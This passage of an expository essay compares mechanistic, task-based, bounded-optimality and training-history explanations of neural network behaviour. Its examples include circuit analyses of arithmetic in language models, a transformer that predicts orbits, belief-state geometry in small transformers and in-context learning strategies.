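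Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that we should expect an explanation to exist. A network can handle new cases only if it has exploited regularities in its training data, and regularities permit shorter descriptions. For example, the positions of an ideal pendulum over time follow from one equation and the starting conditions. A network that generalizes should therefore contain structure that a shorter description can capture. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the further claim that people could understand that description the *principle of explanatory optimism*. They present it as a conjecture, and hold that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless it is true. Lillicrap and Kording's argument about balloons and clowns is a reason to doubt it for networks that learn about the world. It should be more likely to hold for arithmetic, which has a short algorithm that children learn.

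### How researchers find and test a mechanism

Single units are poor building blocks for an explanation because most respond to several unrelated things. Researchers instead look for *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognizable, such as a mention of Texas. A *circuit* is a small set of connected components that performs the computation for a particular task.

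Researchers can look for a feature by training a *probe*, a simple model that predicts some quantity from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present. But *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points out that several quantities may be readable from the same activity, and that a probe cannot show which of them the network uses. To find out, researchers need to intervene by changing part of the internal activity while keeping the input fixed. They then check whether the output changes as the proposed mechanism implies.

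Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, did this with *activation patching*. They gave a language model the problem "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158, but replaced the activity of one component with its activity on "21 + 17 =", whose answer is 38. If the replacement makes 158 less probable or 38 more probable, the component matters to the calculation. Repeating the procedure across the network gave them a candidate circuit. To test the circuit, they let it run normally and fixed every other component at its average activity over many arithmetic problems. They then calculated

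faithfulness = (C − N) / (W − N)

Here W is the whole network's support for the correct answer, N is the support that remains when every component is fixed at its average, and C is the support when only the circuit runs normally. In Llama 3 8B, an openly available model from Meta, the circuit scored 0.96, which means it gives nearly the same answers as the whole network. The score measures only behavioral faithfulness, so it doesn't show how the circuit reaches those answers.

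In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a more elaborate method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a *replacement model* that approximates much of the original's activity with 30 million features, few of which are active at once. For a single prompt, they could then trace which features activated which others on the way to the output. Such a trace is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested it by changing features in that model.

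Their introductory example is the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The trace ran from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. To test whether the model really used Texas as an intermediate step, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut operating alongside the two steps, so the model did not depend entirely on either route.

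### How a language model adds 36 and 59

When Lindsey and colleagues traced the model's answer to 36 + 59, they found two paths working in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for the approximate size of each number activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for a sum near 92.

The other path handles only the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings. This feature works like an entry in a memorized addition table and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Neither path contains the answer, but together they determine it, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

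No step in this procedure carries a one. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and to add through weight changes that improved its predictions.

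Task-based explanation accounts well for the model's statement that it carries when it adds, since people who write about addition usually describe carrying. But it doesn't show that the statement is false. Someone who saw only the model's correct answer and this statement would have concluded that the model carries.

The researchers then looked for the feature for endings of 6 and 9 in other text. It was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so predicting the year of volume 36 requires adding 36 to 1959, which gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends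 in 8. The citation contains no explicit addition problem, so their description of the feature could easily have failed this test.

Nikankin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method in four other models. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers (roughly 1.5% of the layer) were enough to produce correct answers. Each neuron seemed to follow a simple rule. For example, one responded to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and slightly raised the probability of numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even. For 226 − 68, many such small contributions add up to make 158 the most probable answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and place it between a general algorithm and memorization of individual sums.

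They matched 91% of the most important neurons to a rule of this kind and then disabled the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on problems where it did not. Disabling the neurons for rules relevant to a given problem also reduced accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons for irrelevant rules.

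The account explains mistakes less well. Problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected that the model might fail where too few rules applied. The neurons did give the correct answer slightly less total support when the model got a problem wrong. The evidence is also limited to models that read a number such as 226 as a single token, and so don't receive the separate digits that column addition needs. Models that read one digit at a time might learn a different method.

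These results only partly support optimism about explaining trained networks. A person can understand each rule, but the researchers had to examine 3,200 neurons for each of the four operations. The resulting description is long, even though a short algorithm exists for the same problem.

### A network that predicts orbits without Newton's law

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict a planet's position. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force between the planet and the sun, and his law also applied to problems the ellipses did not cover. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that can predict orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

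They simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next positions. It did so almost perfectly for solar systems that it had not seen, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how well predictions fit the true values, and 1 is a perfect fit.)

The researchers next adapted the network to related tasks by *fine-tuning*, which means training it further on a small new set of examples. One task was to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law the force is

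F = G *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. After training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them resembling Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), which does not involve distance at all. The same search recovered the correct law every time from a comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

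They also ran a broader test with 100 small artificial tasks whose answers were simple functions of those masses, positions and velocities. A network that relied on these quantities should have given similar predictions for similar physical situations. This network often gave different predictions for similar situations and similar predictions for very different ones.

The network's success with orbits did not reveal any of this, because one can extend an ellipse without calculating a force. Predicting the path does not require the planet's mass either. The sun pulls a heavier planet harder, but that planet is proportionally harder to accelerate, so its mass almost cancels out. The force itself does depend directly on the mass. Training on orbits therefore did little to make the network represent the mass, which the new task required, and provided little evidence from which to infer it. This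 makes part of the failure less surprising, and it makes the comparison with a model that received the masses somewhat unequal. But it does not explain why the force law left out distance, which the network could have worked out from the positions.

Vafa and colleagues chose not to look for circuits in the network, arguing that the internals of large models are hard to understand and may not reflect how a model behaves on new data. Their experiment therefore supports the mechanistic view's premise that good performance does not establish what a network has learned, but not the claim that circuit analysis is the way to find out.

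Another of their results favors task-based explanation. They trained networks of five architectures on records of the board game Othello. When they fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often produced the wrong position, but with exactly the same legal moves as the true one. In a statistical test, all five kinds of network tended to treat positions with the same legal moves as alike. Predicting the next legal move never required the networks to distinguish such positions, so someone who had thought carefully about the training task could have expected this result.

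*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the orbital failure to the way the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate symbol. At the start of training, neighboring intervals were no more related than any other pair. The network never learned an accurate map of space from these symbols, so it could not measure distances reliably.

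Liu and colleagues instead trained networks on continuous coordinates in simplified orbits and varied how many earlier positions each network could use. A network with only the current and previous positions can predict the next one roughly as follows:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

It therefore has to work out the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A probe read the force from this network almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. In a network that could use 100 positions, the R² for force was about 0.9, but a probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998). The network that relied on ellipses was also more accurate over long stretches of an orbit.

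Two networks trained on the same data with the same objective arrived at different internal solutions, and the one closer to Newton's predicted less accurately. This is better evidence for the mechanistic premise than the original failure, which could have come from the choice of symbols. This evidence still relies on probes, which show what information a network contains but not how the network uses it. Liu and colleagues only speculate that the Newtonian network would cope better with situations unlike its training data.

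### Mechanism and behavior as parts of one explanation

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, accept that many algorithms can perform the same task, but they call the contrast between mechanistic and behavioral approaches "at best, misleading". In the philosophy of science, a mechanism is a set of parts and activities organized so that they produce some phenomenon, and researchers have to describe the phenomenon before they can look for what produces it. Behavior also helps them choose between candidate mechanisms, because unusual errors or the way performance breaks down may indicate which algorithm is at work, as with GPT-4's uneven accuracy across cipher shifts. Interventions inside a network depend on behavior too, since researchers usually judge them by the change in output.

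Williams and colleagues also question whether a network has one correct division into parts. A common method of extracting features can produce many fine-grained features or fewer coarse ones, depending on settings the experimenter chooses. Many researchers treat this as a defect that a better method would remove. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study molecules, cells, organs and ecosystems without asking which level is the real one. They think controlling a model's outputs may require a different division from detecting deception. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue instead that each network has a single underlying explanation, which other explanations match more or less closely.

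Research on arithmetic gives some support to both positions. Zhou and colleagues had earlier explained addition in language models by features that repeat at regular intervals along the number line. Nikankin and colleagues regard this as a partial view of a larger collection of rules. Interventions can test whether the parts named in each description have the claimed effects. The schoolbook description would fail that test, but two other descriptions may both pass, and researchers then have to choose between them based on what they need the explanation for.

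### How much mechanistic accounts cover and predict

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They describe their published examples, which are successes, as evidence that certain mechanisms exist, not as a survey of how the model usually works.

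More recent reviews describe similar limits. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), most detailed circuit analyses concern small models, narrow tasks or artificial benchmarks, and explaining one behavior in GPT-2 Small is still far from explaining planning or deception in a leading system. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that most circuit-finding methods explain the choice of a single token, whereas many important behaviors develop over long sequences of tokens. It also warns that an intervention that works on one model may not work on another.

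Low coverage would matter less if mechanistic accounts regularly predicted behavior that nobody would have expected from the training task. The clearest candidate is a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse. Because training rewards predicting one word at a time, Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise each line and look for a rhyme only at the end. They gave it a first line ending in "grab it" and found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active before it began the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". They found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined.

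This discovery surprised people who had reasoned from the training task. A defender of task-based explanation can answer that poets choose the middle of a line with its ending in mind, so anticipating the ending helps a network predict the middle. But this answer came after the result, which weakens it. Lindsey and colleagues say that their analyses revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, but they acknowledge that this is a subjective judgment and that they did not register their hypotheses in advance.

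The finished couplet also looks much the same whether the model planned it or not. The mechanism predicted how the model would behave after researchers altered its internal activity. This is strong evidence about causes, but it differs from predicting how an unaltered model will respond to a new prompt, as McCoy and colleagues did on eleven tasks.

The study of invented facts comes closer to that kind of prediction. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for being unable to answer a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Lindsey and colleagues found some evidence that this suppression caused a real error, in which the model recognized an author's name and wrongly guessed that it could name one of that person's papers. The training task explains why a language model guesses at all, since a plausible guess is usually better than none when predicting text. The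 mechanism suggests, more specifically, that a model should be especially likely to give false answers about people whose names it recognizes but about whom it has learned little else. A single traced error does not establish this, but anyone could test it without access to the model's internals.

### Simon's reply

Simon thought that most of the detail inside an ant might not affect its path. Mechanistic research partly supports this. Nikankin and colleagues found that a small percentage of neurons was enough for arithmetic in the models they studied. Lindsey and colleagues describe many of the features in their traces as "boring", because they indicate only that a prompt involves numbers or that the answer should be a number. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* similarly proposes a companion science to mechanistic interpretability that would describe training through broad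 averages and leave out most of the particulars. It compares mechanistic interpretability to biology and places the companion science closer to physics.

But Simon's own example, the DONALD + GERALD puzzle, depended on the solver, because one with a different strategy would have searched differently. The model's paths for adding 36 and 59 are a strategy in this sense. Simon classed strategies as learned, so he might have counted the model's method of addition as a product of its environment. But knowing where a strategy came from does not identify it, and in this case the model's own description of its method was wrong.

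Simon would also have pointed out that different strategies give the same answer when they work, so the strategy should show in the mistakes. A person who forgets to carry gets a sum ten too small, while a model that combines a correct last digit with a poor estimate of the sum's size should sometimes be ten too high or ten too low.

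## The case for combining the task with the machine's limits

Some explanations treat a network's behavior as the best response to its task among the responses the machine can execute. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's way of adding 36 and 59 may be sensible for a machine that has to produce its next token after a fixed number of layers, without writing down a carry, even though it would be strange for a person with pencil and paper. Researchers who use such explanations need to know what the task rewards and what the machine cannot do, but they may not need to trace its circuits.

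### The best policy and the best program

A formal version of this view comes from Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They describe an agent by its *agent function*, which assigns an action to every possible history of observations. If V(*f*, **E**) is the average score that the function *f* earns in a set of environments **E**, the ideal agent has the function

*f*<sub>opt</sub> = argmax<sub>*f*</sub> V(*f*, **E**)

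which means the *f* with the highest score of all. The formula doesn't mention a machine, and usually no real machine can run this function, because the next observation arrives before the machine has finished calculating. A chess program that searched until it had found the right move might take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long, and it would lose on time.

Russell and Subramanian therefore choose among programs. If L<sub>M</sub> is the set of programs that a machine M can run, the best one is

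*l*<sub>opt</sub> = argmax<sub>*l* ∈ L<sub>M</sub></sub> V(*l*, M, **E**)

A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold an enormous but finite number of different programs, so at least one of them must have the best average result against chess grandmasters under tournament rules. An agent that runs such a program is *bounded-optimal*, though it will still make moves that a perfect player would avoid.

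Their main illustration is a mail sorter, which has to read the address on each letter and send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three procedures for reading an address. In figures taken from one of their examples, the procedures have expected scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. If a letter arrives every 6 seconds, the third procedure never finishes in time, and the best program runs only the second. On a machine twice as fast, the third procedure takes 3.5 seconds and becomes the best. The task is the same in both cases, so the difference in accuracy comes from the machine.

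This is close to Simon's explanation of an overloaded bridge by its load and structure together, but makes a stronger claim. Simon's work on limited agents mostly concerned *satisficing*, in which an agent deliberates until it finds an option that meets a preset standard. A bounded-optimal agent is by definition the best that its machine allows, which a satisficing agent need not be. Russell and Subramanian accept that the best procedure may be "neither elegant nor illuminating". The large collection of small rules that Nikankin and colleagues found for arithmetic would fit that description.

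For a neural network, the architecture corresponds to the machine and each setting of the weights to a program. The correspondence is imperfect because training doesn't compare all possible settings and may never reach the best one. So when a network falls short of the ideal, the cause may be its architecture or its training procedure.

### Simon's condition

In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) applied the same idea to human thinking, which they treat as the optimal use of limited computational resources. They argue that this can reconcile people's most impressive abilities with their apparent irrationality, because a shortcut that leads to errors may still be the best policy for a mind with little time or memory. Their reply to commentaries, *Advancing rational analysis to the algorithmic level*, connects the method to Marr's algorithmic level. Limits on time or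 memory rule out many procedures that the problem alone would permit, so knowing those limits helps identify the procedure people use.

In a commentary, *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, Rahnev (2020) complained that the method sometimes turns into a claim that humans are resource-rational. An experimenter can use the best possible behavior as a standard for people or networks without assuming that they meet it.

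*The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis* (Anderson, 1988) discusses where the mind's fixed structure belongs in a rational analysis. In a 1991 comment on rational analysis, Simon argued that researchers have to find a system's limits by experiment and cannot deduce them from the task. For example, nothing in the DONALD + GERALD puzzle implies that human short-term memory holds about seven chunks.

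### Networks that track a hidden state

Researchers can test the combined view most precisely when they know what produced the training data. Suppose a source switches between two hidden states, A and B, and prints a symbol at every step. An observer sees only the symbols and at first considers the two states equally likely. Then a symbol appears that A prints with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.3. Because the states started out equally likely and A is three times as likely as B to print this symbol, the observer's probabilities become 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B.

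The source may now switch. If it stays in its current state 80% of the time, the probability of A at the next step is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. The observer's *belief*, meaning the probabilities assigned to the hidden states, is now 65:35. The same symbol should appear again with probability 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.69. In general,

new belief = η T<sup>(x)</sup> / (sum of the entries of η T<sup>(x)</sup>)

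where η is the row of current probabilities. The matrix T<sup>(x)</sup> contains, for each pair of states, the probability that a source in the first state prints the symbol *x* and moves to the second.

An ideal observer would predict the symbols this way, whatever the observer is made of. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such beliefs inside small transformers. In their main experiment the source had three hidden states, so a belief consisted of three probabilities that add up to 1. One can draw it as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about a different state. Each sequence of symbols leads the ideal observer to some point, and for this source the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

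Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the symbols and recorded the 64 numbers its last layer passed on for every possible input. They used linear regression to find the two-dimensional view of these numbers that best matched the ideal beliefs, and the fractal appeared. With so many numbers, a regression might find a match by chance, so they ran controls. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked for the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression put every point at the center of the triangle.

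A second source produced two random bits and then a third bit that depended on whether the first two differed. An ideal observer of this source can hold 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit but different predictions for later ones. The network was trained only to predict the next bit, but the distances between its internal patterns matched the distances between beliefs (an R² of 0.95) far better than those between next-bit predictions (0.31). Shai and colleagues had to combine the activity of all layers to find this match. Only the next-bit prediction has to reach the last layer, so a network can discard the other distinctions before then.

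By themselves, these results favor task-based explanation. Shai and colleagues predicted a detailed pattern of internal activity from the source of the data, whereas McCoy and colleagues predicted only behavior. But the regression is a kind of probe, so it does not show that the network uses the pattern. The prediction also required a complete description of the source, and nobody has one for internet text.

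*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) adds the machine's limits to the analysis. An ideal observer computes each belief from the one before, but a transformer gathers information from earlier positions by *attention*, which adds up contributions from all of them at once. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore worked out the best update that one layer of attention could make. It starts from the long-run average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier symbol.

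In the two-state example, suppose the first symbol appears twice in a row. The ideal observer's probability for A goes from 50% to 65% and then to about 71%. The constrained update adds 15 points to the initial 50% for the latest symbol and 9 for the earlier one, which counts for less because the source may have switched since. The total is 74%, which is too high because the update calculates each correction as if its symbol were the only evidence.

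Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on the three-state source and examined their activity halfway through the layer, just after attention. The activity formed a fractal there too, but it matched the constrained beliefs rather than the ideal ones. The second half of the layer, which processes each position separately, then transformed this pattern into nearly the ideal one. They had also derived that a symbol's influence should be multiplied by 1 − 3*x* at each step, where *x* is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. At *x* = 0.15, the influence falls to 55% after one step and 30% after two, and the attention they measured followed this curve closely.

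When *x* is greater than one third, the factor is negative, so the influence of a symbol should alternate between positive and negative. At *x* = 0.5, for example, the source always leaves its current state, so evidence for a state at one step is evidence against it at the next. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single *attention head*, the unit that computes one set of these weights, cannot produce this alternation. Networks with one head predicted worse at these values of *x*, and their internal geometry was incomplete. Networks with two heads came close to the best possible predictions, with one head supplying the positive contributions and the other the negative ones.

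In this case the limit follows from the definition of attention, and the researchers could test it by adding a head. The limit noticeably affected predictions only where the source required alternation and the network had a single head. Elsewhere it shaped the intermediate activity but left the output nearly ideal, so someone who studied only the behavior would have missed it. The evidence comes from very small networks and one family of artificial sources. The match also worsened when symbols revealed more about the hidden state, and Piotrowski and colleagues could not explain why one predicted component had the wrong sign at the first two positions.

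### When a network memorizes and when it generalizes

The combined view has also produced a quantitative account of in-context learning. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on a mixture of related tasks. In the simplest version, each task is an urn containing balls of several colors in fixed proportions. The network sees balls drawn with replacement from one urn and has to predict the color of the next.

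Suppose the training data come from only two urns. One has 90% red balls and the other has 30%, and the rest are blue. The network has just seen two red balls. A *memorizing predictor* compares the two urns it has stored. The first would produce two red balls with probability 0.81 and the second with probability 0.09, so the first is nine times as likely. The predicted probability that the next ball is red is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. A *generalizing predictor* gives equal prior probability to every possible proportion of red balls. It adds one to the count of each color, which gives 3/4 = 0.75.

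The memorizing predictor does better on the training urns. But if the balls came from a new urn with 60% red, it would eventually settle on its 30% urn as the closer match and keep predicting 30%, while the generalizing predictor's estimate would approach 60%.

Earlier research had found that transformers trained on few tasks behave like the memorizing predictor and those trained on many behave like the generalizing one. At intermediate numbers of tasks, a network often generalizes early in training and memorizes later. This is puzzling if one considers the training task alone, because memorizing nearly always gives a lower average penalty, or *loss*, on the training data. Wurgaft and colleagues propose that training weighs this advantage against complexity. In their model, the network's prediction is a weighted average of the two predictors, and the weight on memorizing is

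*w* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−η</sup>)

where

η = γ N<sup>1−α</sup> ΔL − ln 2 × (K<sub>M</sub><sup>β</sup> − K<sub>G</sub><sup>β</sup>)

Here η is a single number, not the row of probabilities above. At η = 0 the two predictors have equal weight, and at η = 2 the memorizing one has about 88%. N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in loss. K<sub>M</sub> and K<sub>G</sub> are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing predictors. To estimate them, Wurgaft and colleagues compressed each predictor's code and stored data with four standard programs and used the smallest compressed size. The memorizing predictor has to store every urn, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks.

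The remaining three numbers, α, β and γ, describe the learner. α sets how quickly additional training steps lose their value as evidence, β sets how heavily complexity counts, and γ sets how much weight the loss receives.

Early in training N is small, so the memorizing predictor's complexity outweighs its lower loss and the network generalizes. As N grows, the advantage in loss accumulates and the network starts to memorize. Adding tasks makes the memorizing predictor more complex, which delays this change. Setting η to zero gives the time of the change, and the model implies that this time should grow faster than in proportion to the number of tasks.

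Wurgaft and colleagues tested the model on urns, linear regression and a simple classification problem, in 72 combinations of setting, network width, prompt length and task dimension. Each combination included 11 training runs, with between 4 and 4,096 tasks. They estimated α, β and γ from 80% of the conditions in a combination and checked the predictions on the rest, without using the networks' weights. The average R² was 0.97 for linear regression, the rank correlation was 0.97 for urns, and agreement was 0.92 for classification.

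They also checked predictions of the formula that they had not fitted directly. As predicted, the time to the crossover grew faster than the number of tasks. But when they extended training to 2 million steps for 256 tasks and 10 million for 512, the networks moved toward memorizing more slowly than predicted. In many of the main runs, the networks also leveled off before memorizing completely, which the formula does not allow for. Gradually reducing the size of the training steps sometimes removed this discrepancy, but in one case that depended on whether the warm-up at the start of training lasted 500 or 5,000 steps.

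The tests were narrow in other ways too. The networks were tiny, the two candidate predictors had exact formulas, and the model applies only after an initial period of training. The quantitative fits are for sequences from the training tasks, but whether a network memorizes or generalizes matters mainly because of how it will handle unfamiliar tasks.

This account also uses "limit" more broadly than usual. If a network eventually memorizes, its architecture can run the memorizing program, so the architecture did not prevent it from memorizing earlier. In the model, slow learning and a bias toward simple solutions delay memorizing, and both belong to the training process as much as to the finished machine.

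### Limits chosen after the fact

Any behavior is optimal for some machine. If a network makes a certain mistake, an analyst can imagine a machine that can run only the program that makes it, and that program is then the best the machine can run. Bounded optimality therefore rules out no behavior unless the analyst specifies the machine independently of the behavior to be explained. An analyst who keeps adjusting the machine's limits to fit the behavior is open to Gould and Lewontin's criticism of adaptationism.

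Russell and Subramanian avoid the problem by specifying the machine first and then proving which program is best for it. Piotrowski and colleagues largely avoid it too, because anyone who knows how attention works could have worked out, before training a network, that it would need a second head.

Wurgaft and colleagues are more open to criticism because they estimated all three numbers from the outputs that the model was meant to explain. They can reply that three is very few, since fitting a separate weight for every condition would often have taken more than 900 numbers. Their formula also rules out some outcomes. If memorizing has the lower loss, γ is positive and α is below 1, then η can only rise during training, so a network that first memorized and later generalized would contradict the model.

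That reply holds for most of the results but not all. In three classification conditions with few tasks, the networks memorized when the model predicted they would not. Wurgaft and colleagues suspected that copying a label from the prompt is harder for a transformer than the compressed code suggests. They multiplied the code size of the generalizing predictor by five in those three conditions only, and the fit improved. They may be right, and they report the change openly, but they had no measurement of that difficulty apart from the networks' behavior.

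Analysts can also choose the list of candidate strategies after seeing the results. Wurgaft and colleagues first observed that their networks behaved like one of two predictors and then built the model from those two. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes transformers that unexpectedly ended up combining memorized and in-context information on a task that either strategy alone could have solved. It also reports that one strategy can help another to emerge. Adding a third predictor might account for the combined strategy, but it is not obvious how a weighted average in which one strategy gains only what the other loses could represent cooperation between them.

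Independent measurements could settle much of this. α also describes how quickly a network's loss falls during training, so researchers could estimate it from the loss curve and use the predictions only for the test. β fell steadily as the networks became wider, so researchers could fit that trend to some widths and then predict, without further fitting, when a network of another width will begin to memorize. For complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues suggest replacing compressed code with a measure of how many effective parameters a network uses to implement a solution. If that measure showed copying to be about five times as complex as the compressed code implied, it would justify their correction.

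Simon's figure for short-term memory already meets this standard, because it came from experiments other than the puzzle. Wurgaft and colleagues could test their estimates similarly by applying the values from one setting to another, but so far they have estimated new values for each.

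## The case for explaining behavior by the course of training

The best program that a machine can run explains a network's behavior only if training finds that program or one close to it. Training can settle on a solution that no small change improves, even though a better one exists. The starting weights and the earliest training data may affect which solution it reaches. Some researchers therefore explain a trained network by its history. They argue that the final task is not a sufficient explanation, because a network can carry traces of earlier conditions, and that describing a circuit in the trained network doesn't explain how the circuit formed.

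### Simon on evolving systems

Simon made a similar argument about firms and species in his second chapter. Some economists held that it doesn't matter whether managers really maximize profit, because competition eliminates the firms that fail to act as if they did. Simon replied that selection leads only to a nearby local maximum, which may not be the highest one. Mount Whitney is the highest point in California, but a climber there who always walks uphill will stop at the top of some hill, which may be Nob Hill in San Francisco.

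A system can remain at a local optimum even when a better one is known. Simon thought that a society starting from scratch would prefer metric to English measures, but that one already using English measures might never find the change worthwhile. Firms and species also adapt to others that are changing at the same time, so they need not reach any predictable equilibrium. To understand them, we have to know how they evolved. This qualifies Simon's explanation of white fur, since we can predict the color from the snow only if selection could reach it by small improvements.

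Training resembles this climb, except that it goes downhill, with the loss as the height. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* compares a network that converges to a local minimum of the loss to a physical system that settles into equilibrium. The comparison does not tell us which minimum the network will reach. But Simon's argument applies less fully to networks than to firms, because a fixed set of training data does not adapt to the network.

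### Asking how a behavior developed

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that AI research pays too little attention to history. The title refers to film crews who leave problems for the editors to correct. They think developers do much the same when they train a model on loosely selected data and then train it further to remove behavior they dislike. They want researchers to ask why a model developed a behavior as well as why it gave a particular output. An account of the training process could apply to every model it produces, whereas a circuit diagram may describe only one set of weights.

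One of their case studies concerns *induction heads*, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier in a text and "Ada" appears again, an induction head makes "Lovelace" more probable. Olsson and colleagues found that these heads form abruptly early in training, just as in-context learning improves. According to later research that Biderman and colleagues cite, a language model relies on the heads less for a task once it has memorized that task in its weights. Someone who examined only the finished model could therefore underestimate the heads' earlier role.

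Timing alone doesn't establish a cause, since a third change can produce two others at the same time. Biderman and colleagues give a stronger example, in which Chen and colleagues changed when a language model developed internal syntactic structure during training and confirmed that this structure caused a later gain in grammatical ability.

Another case study concerns image-classifier neurons that respond mainly to one category. Disabling these neurons in the early and middle layers of a finished network does little harm and sometimes improves its accuracy, although researchers once hoped that such neurons would make networks easy to interpret. An adaptationist who looked for their purpose in the finished network might therefore not find one.

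Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, looked for it at the beginning of training instead. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on a large collection of photographs called ImageNet. They scored each neuron by

selectivity = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*)

where *a* is its average activity for its favorite category and *b* its average activity for all the others. A neuron that responds equally to everything scores 0, and one that responds to a single category scores 1. Selectivity rose sharply in all parts of the network during the first epoch (one complete pass through the training data). In the early and middle layers it then fell over the next three to five epochs and leveled off. It stayed high in the last layers, which have to identify the category.

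The researchers then added a penalty for selectivity in the early and middle layers. A network penalized from the start was significantly less accurate than a normal one, while a network penalized from epoch 5 onward did about as well as a normal one. The two penalized networks had the same objective from epoch 5, so the difference between them came from the first five epochs. The penalty may have disturbed early training in other ways, and Ranadive and colleagues do not know how early selectivity helps. They speculate that the network starts out nearly linear, which lets all its layers learn crude shortcuts for recognizing categories. Biderman and colleagues describe the selective neurons that survive as a "vestigial remnant" of this stage.

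### Simple statistics first

Networks also learn in a fairly regular order. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) found that image networks first classify pictures by simple statistics and use more complex ones only later. The simplest is the mean, the average value of each pixel. The covariance, which measures how pairs of pixels vary together, comes next.

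Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, suggest a mathematical reason for this order. For an input *x* that is a single number with mean μ, the average loss is

E[L(*x*)] = L(μ) + ½ L″(μ) E[(*x* − μ)²] + ⅙ L‴(μ) E[(*x* − μ)³] + …

Each term after the first multiplies a statistic of the data by a derivative of the loss, which measures how the loss responds to changes in the input. The fractions shrink quickly (the next is 1/24), so the complex statistics should matter little until training has made the network sensitive to them. Belrose and colleagues offer this argument as motivation and rely on experiments for evidence.

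They trained networks on real images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. They then altered test images from one category to give them the means and covariances of another. A network that used only these statistics would classify an airplane as a bird if the image had been given the statistics of birds. After 1,024 of its 65,536 training steps, one type of network chose the category that matched the altered statistics more than 40% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. By the end of training, networks were much less sensitive to these statistics and often chose that category less than 10% of the time.

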